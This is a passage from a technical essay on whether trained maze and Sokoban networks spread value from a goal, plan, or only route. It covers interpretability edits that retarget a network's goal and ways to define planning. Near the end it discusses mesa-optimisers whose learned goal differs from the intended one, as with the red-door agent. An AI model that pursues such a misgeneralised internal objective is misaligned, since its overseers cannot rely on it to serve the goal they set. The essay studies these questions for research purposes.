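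| Flood from G that ignores direction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Search from S | never | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With correct backups, the 1 at a2 never reaches a1 through the door, because a traveller can't go through it from a1 to a2. S gets its value of 0.6561 through b1 at iteration 5. One iteration later, a1 gets 0.9 × 0.6561, or about 0.590, because the only way out of a1 is through S.

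A flood that ignores direction goes through the door the wrong way and reaches S at iteration 3. As a result, the traveller goes to a1, where a closed door stops it. We can detect this mistake from the traveller's behaviour alone.

Search from S reaches a1 at step 1 and can't enter a2 from there. It continues along the other arm and stops when it reaches G at step 5. It finds the same path as value iteration, so the path alone doesn't show which method was used. The timing at a1 does show this, because a1 is among the first cells that the search reaches and the last to receive a value.

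The result of dead-end filling depends on which neighbours it counts. If a2 counts as an open neighbour of a1, every cell has two neighbours and the rule deletes nothing. If only cells that the traveller can enter count, a1 has one exit and is deleted in the first round, then a2 is deleted, leaving the correct route. A flood that took the door into account would match value iteration's timing exactly, so this test can show the direction of the computation but not whether it carries values.

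No published study seems to have run this test on a trained maze network, so all of these outcomes are predictions. Ordinary training mazes have no one-way doors, so experimenters would have to train a new network, which might learn a different method, as DT-Net may have done when its training mazes included loops. Text transformers are easier to test, because a list of connections can include the step from a2 to a1 and omit the reverse. Sokoban already has irreversible moves, since the player can push a box into a corner but can't pull it out.

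### Moving the goal inside a trained network

A researcher can also change the network's internal record of the goal without changing the maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with a policy that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese. The policy is a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights. It takes a picture of a loop-free maze and chooses a move.

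During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the policy sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner instead.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at plots and found eleven channels with high activations at the cheese's position. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes, then checked whether the policy's most likely move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. It changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, though the 11 per cent suggests that they also carry something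 else.

In another experiment, researchers set one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5. The policy often went to the maze location corresponding to that activation instead of to the cheese.

To measure this control, they removed the cheese, tried to steer the network to each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to that square. On 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the goal. Control was also weaker for targets farther from the policy's habitual path to the top right corner.

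These edits show that the network has a goal input that a researcher can move, but not that anything spreads from it. The edited channels mark where the cheese is, not how far other cells are from it. A network that searched outward from its starting position would also change its route if someone changed its record of the goal's location, and so would one that moved in the goal's general direction.

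In another experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted a maze's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese and called the difference the *cheese vector*. Subtracting this vector from the activations while the policy ran often made it ignore the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another maze with different walls if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. A value map would not transfer like this, because different walls give the same cells different distances from the goal.

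The policy's choices depend on the walls. In one pair of mazes with the same straight-line distances, the policy was much less likely to pursue the cheese when the route to it was longer. Straight-line distance also helped predict its choices after accounting for the number of steps, and true values would not explain this. The effect is small, since leaving out straight-line distance lowered the prediction's accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent. Some later part of the network must combine the goal with the walls, and it could do so by propagation or by a cruder method.

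Changing an activation partway along the route would be a better test of propagation. On the ring without the door, holding a1 at zero throughout the computation should leave a2 at 1 and lower the settled value of S from 0.81 to 0.6561. If the network instead searched outward from S, blocking the signal at a1 should affect a2, which lies beyond it, but not S.

Later work applied similar edits to a smaller policy that has to collect up to three keys in a fixed order before it reaches a gem. In this network, the same channels responded to all the targets, at different strengths. In a four-armed maze without locks, the unedited policy went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer sent it to the green key first in 94 per cent. In another test, setting activations to zero over three of the arms reliably sent it down the fourth.

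In this policy, strongly negative activations followed the corridors that the agent still had to visit, which looks more like a map than the cheese channels do. But the experimenters didn't test whether those activations varied with distance from the target or appeared near it first. Their edits are evidence that the target can be moved, but not that value spreads from it.

### Reading the mechanism from the kernels

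*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 study of a Sokoban network, uses the network's weights to show which way the computation runs. This evidence is especially useful because *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes retargeting as infeasible in Sokoban. Certain channels each represent pushing a box in one direction, and a high activation on a square means that the network plans to push a box that way from there. The kernels between these channels extend paths forward from boxes by shifting activation one square in the direction of the push, and backward from targets by shifting it the opposite way. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels pass back along a blocked path until the path fades and another can replace it. When the researchers made the activations at one such wall positive, the network planned a path straight through it. Four more networks,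 trained from different random starting weights, had similar kernels. Part of this signal starts at the goal, but it isn't value as a Bellman backup would compute it, because the activations don't record path length, even though training penalised every step.

### A distance that a probe can read may go unused

Finding distances from the goal in a network's activations would not show that the network spreads value outward either. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) makes this point about its own probes and tests them with interventions. Interventions supported the probe results for Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer, but not those for HRM.

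Probes that seem alike can give very different results. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, edits based on a probe for box movements changed the agent's move as intended 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for a probe for the agent's own movements. Editing the channels that the researchers had identified by inspection worked better in both cases (86.3 and 53.2 per cent). The researchers think that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

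Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent can ignore exact distances in its input. They described each goal to the agent by its shortest-path distances from 256 landmarks. On a large maze, agents succeeded 30.0 per cent of the time with these distances and 31.9 per cent with random numbers that identified the goal but had almost no correlation with distance. Attaching the same kind of random code to the agent's own position, instead of to the goal, raised success by about 40 percentage points. These agents seem to have needed information about their own position much more than their distance from the goal.

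The result is less clear on other mazes. In nine comparisons between exact distances and distances that a network had learned to estimate, the exact ones clearly helped in two, by as much as 19.5 points of success, and hurt in one. But on the large maze, a probe could have read exact distances from the agent's input even though the agent would have done just as well without them.

Sakib and colleagues also consider trained probes uninformative for judging their distance codes, and instead calculated the codes' accuracy directly. If the maze never changes, a flexible probe can learn the map and work out distances using only the goal's coordinates, so the distances would come from the probe rather than the network.

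A probe's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. Rodrigues and Kang used probes to predict from HRM's final states whether it had drawn a valid path in a maze, with 95.7 per cent accuracy from the high-level state and 92.1 per cent from the low-level one. Unless they balanced the examples, always answering "valid" would be right about 93 per cent of the time.

A useful baseline for a probe that predicts distance from the goal would be the same probe trained on the activations of a network with random weights. Repeated convolutions pass information outward from the goal even before training, so these activations may already encode distance to some extent.

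In an ordinary maze, a probe also can't distinguish value from a step count, because each determines the other. It can if some steps reduce value more than others. On the ring with mud at a1, S and b2 are both three steps from the goal, but S has a value of 0.6561 and b2 has 0.81. A network that spreads value should represent these two cells differently, and changing its record of either value should change the moves that depend on it.

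## Is spreading value from a goal planning, or routing with the goal as an input?

Suppose a trained network passes every test for value iteration. Its signal starts at the goal, reflects one-way doors and favours the route with the smaller total penalty. Researchers could still disagree about whether the network plans, because they define planning in different ways. Some of their definitions don't clearly cover value iteration even when an ordinary program runs it exactly.

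### Definitions of planning and optimisation

The broadest definition of planning comes from reinforcement learning. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines it as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. A *model* is anything that predicts the next state and reward from a state and action. On the ring of eight cells, the model is the list of moves and their rewards, and the policy is the best move at each cell. The chapter counts dynamic programming, which includes value iteration, as a clear case of planning.

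A maze experiment in the same chapter shows that value can spread outward from a goal without any planning. An agent explores a maze of 47 cells and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. After each move, it updates its estimate of that move's value, using much the same formula as the Bellman backup. In the first episode, only the last move before the goal gets a value. Value then spreads back from the goal by roughly one cell per episode. The chapter calls this the nonplanning agent because it learns only from moves it has actually made.

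Another agent also remembers where each move led. After every real step, it picks 50 remembered moves at random and updates their values as if it had just made them. By the end of the second episode, its policy reached almost back to the start. It needed about three episodes to become nearly optimal, while the nonplanning agent needed about 25. Both agents use the same update, but the second one plans, by this definition, because it also applies the update to moves that it simulates with a model.

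A value iteration network qualifies too, since it runs all its backups before the traveller moves. Its model is the kernels and the reward image. This model may be wrong about walls, but the chapter treats planning with a wrong model as planning that leads to a poor policy. So a traveller that tries to walk through a wall may still be following the result of planning.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as plans or policies, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. They count planning algorithms as optimisers. A bottle cap is not one, however well it keeps the water in, because its designer did the search for a good shape. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they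 call it a *mesa-optimiser*.

A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a general path-finding algorithm. Training that favours short descriptions might therefore find an algorithm that solves all mazes, even if the network only ever sees one maze.

They also give a simple model of when search inside the network pays off. Training has an amount P of optimisation to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x units of optimisation for itself costs f(x), and the rest of the budget goes into tuning its responses. Each situation then receives a total of

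(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that f(x) is 100x and there are N situations. One more unit of search takes 100/N units of tuning away from each situation and gives one unit back, so search is a net gain when N is more than 100. There are far more than 100 possible mazes, but they don't each need a completely different policy. A habit such as avoiding short dead ends helps in nearly all of them, so this model probably overestimates the pressure toward search.

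Engineers built the search into the 2016 value iteration network, and the network learned the rewards through training. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this arrangement as *hard-coded optimisation*. The network may be an optimiser, but it isn't an example of training producing one.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, define planning by behaviour, partly because a network might imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly without containing a recognisable model. They look for three signs: the agent copes with new situations drawn from a huge range, learns from fairly little data, and does better when it has more time to compute.

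Their own agent, a recurrent convolutional network with no built-in planning algorithm, showed all three signs in Sokoban. After training on 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. Making it wait for up to ten steps before its first move improved its performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent.

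Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of an agent of this design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. It doesn't need an explicit model of the world, as long as it predicts consequences in some way.

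Researchers trained probes on the activations of an agent that pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". The probe for a square used only the activations at that square, so it could hardly have worked out a route by itself. Together, the predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, a tempting but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. Editing these activations could make the agent form and carry out a different plan.

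*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* separates having a plan from searching for one. Search here means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. The researchers found a plan in their network, and their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They found no explicit search, though they have low confidence in this result. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations, and the benefit of extra thinking time didn't depend on how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

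### The same cases under each definition

The table applies four of these definitions to the same cases. The entries for the trained networks are based on the experiments in earlier sections.

| Case | Takes a model, produces a policy | Searches by an explicit objective | Shows behavioural signs of planning | Forms, evaluates and follows plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value iteration | Yes | Yes, if comparing single moves counts as search | Handles new mazes and uses extra rounds, but does no learning | Evaluates moves, but stores no sequence of them |
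| Value iteration network | Yes, for its latent problem | Yes, if comparing single moves counts, but engineers built this in | Handles new maps and learns from few, but the benefit of extra iterations is unclear | Evaluates moves, but stores no sequence of them |
| DT-Net | Produces a path, apparently without values | Doubtful, since it seems not to score routes | Yes, on loop-free mazes | Marks a path, but seems not to evaluate it |
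| Sokoban network | Yes, with a partial model that it learned | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Plain convolutional network | No known model | None known | Weak on larger maps | None known |

DT-Net is a difficult case for the behavioural definition of planning because the test result depends heavily on which mazes the testers choose. It learned on 9-by-9 mazes and solves far larger ones when it runs for longer, which is the kind of benefit from extra computation that Guez and colleagues look for. But it seems mostly to delete dead ends, and it fails on mazes with loops even when given extra iterations.

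Dead-end filling is also hard to classify under the textbook definition. The maze picture is a model of which cells connect, and the output is a path to the goal. But the chapter also claims that all planning methods that search through states compute values as a key intermediate step. Dead-end filling computes none, so either it isn't planning or the claim is too strong.

A network that fills dead ends could technically be called a learned optimiser, because it has learned a procedure that connects any two marked cells in a loop-free maze. But it can do nothing else, so it is a poor model for studying optimisers with a wider range of goals. Calling it an optimiser also stretches Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because dead-end filling has no objective for comparing one route with another.

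Hubinger and colleagues admit that there is no general, precise definition of an optimiser. The doubtful entries in the table come partly from this lack of a precise definition and partly from missing evidence.

### The argument for planning

Tamar and colleagues contrast planning with the reactive policies of ordinary convolutional networks. A reactive network can make farsighted moves because training selected weights whose moves had good long-term results on the training maps. Value iteration computes the consequences of moves after it receives the map. Tamar and colleagues accept that a reactive network could in principle learn the best move for every possible map, given enough data and a rich enough design.

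The backup also does what one would expect of a planner. It uses a description of where each move leads, compares the moves available at every cell, and produces a policy that works from any starting cell, including on new maps.

Value iteration takes far less work than checking every policy. On a 16-by-16 grid with one goal and four moves at each of the other 255 cells, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵³ possible policies. Twenty rounds of value iteration evaluate only 20,400 moves (20 × 255 × 4) and find an optimal policy, provided that every cell is within 20 steps of the goal. A lookup table prepared in advance for every map couldn't do this, because it would be too large to store.

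### The argument for routing

A value map is still not a plan in Bush and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't single out one course of action. On the ring, it gives the best move even for b2, b3 and b4, which a traveller starting at S will never visit. In the Sokoban network, the probes output "never" for squares that the agent isn't going to use, so they reveal one particular course of action. A value iteration network has no such record, and the sequence S, a1, a2, G appears only when the traveller makes the moves.

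The network also never produces a whole route and then rejects it. It applies the same rule in every round, and the goal's location is part of its input. On this view, the network is just routing to whatever goal it is given.

Computer networks offer a good test case. In *distance-vector routing*, each router keeps an estimate of its distance from every destination. It receives its neighbours' estimates and uses them to update its own, once for each destination:

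D(s) = min over neighbours n of [ cost(s, n) + D(n) ]

The router then sends packets (small units of data) to the neighbour with the lowest total. Calculating that lowest total is the Bellman backup with costs instead of rewards and a minimum instead of a maximum.

Suppose each cell of the ring is a router, every link has length 1, and G is the destination. The distances to G settle at 1 for a2, 2 for a1 and 3 for S. In value iteration, cells closer to G have higher values, so routing and value iteration choose the same next step.

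They also go wrong in the same way. If the link between a1 and a2 fails, a1's distance rises from 2 to 4 and then to 6, while S's rises from 3 to 5. For a while, the two routers use each other's outdated distances, just as the two cells used each other's outdated values when the passage closed midway through value iteration.

The two methods give different results if both links into G fail. With a discount, the highest value left on the ring shrinks by 10 per cent each round towards zero, the correct value. The smallest router distance grows by 1 each round without limit, a fault that engineers call *counting to infinity*. The Routing Information Protocol, a common version of the routing method, stops this by treating a distance of 16 as unreachable. On the ring, the smallest distance would reach 16 after 15 rounds.

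Few people would say these routers plan a packet's journey. If the recursion isn't planning in a router, it is hard to see why it would be planning in a maze.

### What each side can answer

The routing argument is weaker than it looks because a fixed rule that returns the next move describes only one of a router's two jobs. A router forwards a packet by looking up the destination in a table, which involves no planning. But it also calculates the table, using the links and their weights to find a next step for every destination, and this is planning by the textbook definition. Stepping to the neighbour with the highest value is like forwarding a packet, while the backups that produce those values are like calculating the table.

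Engineers can also replace distance-vector routing with *link-state routing*, in which every router receives a map of the whole network and runs Dijkstra's algorithm on it. With the same link weights, packets would take routes with the same total weight. Roboticists use Dijkstra's algorithm for path planning, so whether the computation is called "routing" or "planning" seems to depend more on the field than on the computation itself.

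A fixed rule and a supplied goal don't rule out planning either. Chess programs use the same search procedure in every position, and their programmers define what counts as a win. MuZero, a game-playing system that Bush and colleagues give as an example of planning, also uses a fixed search procedure, which it applies to a learned model of its environment.

Value iteration compares routes implicitly. At backup 5 on the ring, the update at S compares 0.81, the value of the best route through a1, with 0.6561, the value of the best route through b1, so it ranks two whole routes. With mud at a1, S first gets a value of 0.51 from the short route, then switches to the long route when that route's higher value, 0.6561, reaches it.

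This ranking is incomplete, though, because each cell keeps only the value of its best option. In a larger maze, several routes might pass through a1, and S would receive a value only for the best of them, so it would have no list of the alternatives.

Still, value iteration might count as search even in the stricter sense of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, because that definition allows partial plans. Each move available from a cell, together with the value of the cell it leads to, could be a partial plan one step long. The backup evaluates these plans and selects the best. The definition doesn't set a minimum length for a plan, so anyone who rejects this reading has to supply one.

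The Sokoban network goes further because it represents competing routes at the same time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a level in which a box has two equally good paths to its target. Both paths were active at first, but the one with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions inhibit each other, both paths stayed active. This differs from value iteration, which takes the maximum over the options without one directly suppressing another.

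The paper calls this network a mesa-optimiser. Many of the same researchers had analysed it earlier and found no explicit search. They have since learned much more about its mechanism, but part of the disagreement is about terminology. The later paper likens the activations to action values, even though they don't record path length, and treats competition between paths as evidence of internal optimisation. The earlier definition requires the network to evaluate each plan's predicted outcome.

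Exact value iteration is better described as planning, because it predicts the consequences of moves on a map it has just received and uses those predictions to choose between them. The routing view is right that the result is a policy rather than an explicit sequence of actions. That distinction matters to a researcher who wants to read a network's next 50 moves from its activations, but much less to one who wants to know whether the network can handle a new maze.

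### How much can change without retraining?

Networks that get the same yes-or-no answer can also differ greatly. A more informative question is whether a network can handle changes to the map, the goal, the rewards for several goals, the penalties for steps, or the rules of movement without retraining. Exact value iteration can handle all of these because each one only changes its model. A trained network can handle a change only if its input can represent the change and its weights process that input correctly.

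Weighted goals are a useful test for telling value iteration from a plain flood. Suppose b2 on the ring becomes a second goal with a reward of 0.5, and entering it also ends the episode. From S, b2 is two steps away and worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while G is three steps away and worth 0.81. Value iteration sends the traveller to G, whereas a plain flood from both goals would send it to b2 because b2 is closer.

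If the reward at b2 rises to 0.95, going there from S is worth 0.855, so a traveller at S now heads for b2 instead of G. A traveller at a1 still heads for G, which is worth 0.9 from there, compared with about 0.77 for b2. The value map therefore divides the ring into two regions, one for each goal, and the boundary between them moves as the rewards change.

A basic router never has to make this choice, because each packet carries its destination address, but the router's recursion could make it. With a discount factor of 0.9, halving a goal's reward is equivalent to moving it about 6.6 steps further away. Engineers could link both goals to an imaginary destination and add 6.6 steps to the length of the link from b2. The recursion would then send packets from S to G, as value iteration does.

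In the next table, "shown" means researchers tested the trained network on that kind of change and it mostly succeeded. "Needs retraining" means the network can't handle the change with its current weights or input format. "Untested" means there seems to be no published test.

| Network | New maps | New goals | Several weighted goals | New costs | New movement rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | Shown | Shown | Untested | Untested | Needs retraining |
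| MVProp | Shown, including larger maps | Shown | Untested | Untested | Needs a new design if moves are uncertain |
| CALVIN | Shown | Shown | Untested | Untested | Needs retraining |
| Capability Iteration Network | Shown | Shown | Untested, but designers can edit its rewards | Untested, but designers can edit its rewards | Needs a retrained move classifier |
| DT-Net | Shown without loops, fails with them | Shown | Needs retraining | Needs retraining | Needs retraining |
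| Tree-climbing transformer | Shown for new trees | Shown for leaves | Needs retraining | Needs retraining | Untested |
| HRM | Shown at one size | Shown | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Cheese-seeking policy | Shown | Partly, since it sometimes heads for the corner instead | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Sokoban network | Shown, including extra boxes | Shown for new target positions | Untested | Untested | Untested |

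Nearly all the successes are in the first two columns. New maps and goals test whether a network has merely memorised routes, but a plain flood from the goal would also pass. Weighted goals and unequal costs would show whether a network weighs one outcome against another, but researchers have hardly tested them. These tests should be easy to run on the Capability Iteration Network, since its designers only have to edit the reward map.

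"New maps" also covers changes of very different sizes. The Sokoban agent of Guez and colleagues trained with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent with seven. The network analysed in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* could solve a 40-by-40 level only after the researchers made the kernels that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. They didn't have to retrain the network, but they needed to understand its mechanism to make this change.

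Handling new movement rules is the main weakness of networks with fixed kernels. Lee and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of movement, so their good results don't show that one network can switch between them. In principle, value iteration needs only a new list of where each move leads, but a fixed kernel stores that list in its weights, where the input can't change it.

A game with different rules may also need a different kind of value map. Guez and colleagues trained several designs from scratch on two tasks, one of which was finding a way across a 32-by-32 grid with obstacles.

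| Design | Grid, after 1 million steps | Grid, after 10 million steps | Sokoban, after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | 80% | 97% | 56% |
| Guez and colleagues' recurrent network | 30% | 99% | 99% |
| Plain convolutional network | 3% | 90% | 92% |

On the grid, the built-in backup gave the value iteration network a large advantage. In Sokoban, the network did worse than a plain convolutional network, even though Guez and colleagues had added parts to adapt it to the game. This is probably because the state in Sokoban includes the positions of the boxes as well as the player's. The player and four boxes can be placed on an empty 8-by-8 board in about 38 million ways. Exact value iteration could give each arrangement its own value, but the network has only one value for each square. Its planning structure suits some problems, but on others it can be worse than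 having none.

### A goal in the input and a goal in the weights

In nearly all of these networks, the input marks the goal, and moving the mark changes the destination. Training can also fix a goal in an agent's weights. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red and reaching a door earns a reward of 1. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to a door or a red object, depending on which objective training produced.

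"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the objective rewarded in training the *base objective* and the objective a mesa-optimiser uses in its own search the *mesa-objective*. After training, only the mesa-objective affects what the agent does. Nobody supplies it as an input at run time, and the programmers may not know what it is.

The value iteration network mixes the two. Its user chooses the goal cell, but the weights assign a high value to the goal marker and a very low one to obstacles. If training leaves the penalty for obstacles too small, the network will head for the right cell by a route that obstacles block. Its objective then differs from the intended one, even though its destination is correct.

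The cheese-seeking policy has more of its goal in the weights. Its input shows where the cheese is, but training also made it tend to go to the top right corner, which nothing in a new picture marks.

One way to tell whether a network takes its goal as an input or has it in its weights is to remove the goal marker and watch where the traveller goes. Judging by the reward maps that Tamar and colleagues plotted, a value iteration network would then have no cell with a high reward, so its values wouldn't favour any particular destination. A network with a goal in its weights would still head for the same kind of place.

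A network that pursues only the goals in its input is goal-directed in the same way as a car's navigation system, which works systematically toward a destination until the user enters another. Calling a network goal-directed in the stronger sense of having its own aim would require evidence that the aim persists when the input changes.

Whether a network plans is separate from how its goal is set, because the same backups can spread value from a marked cell or from a cell to which the weights assign high reward. The agent trained on red doors could run value iteration without error and still walk past a blue door to reach a red object.
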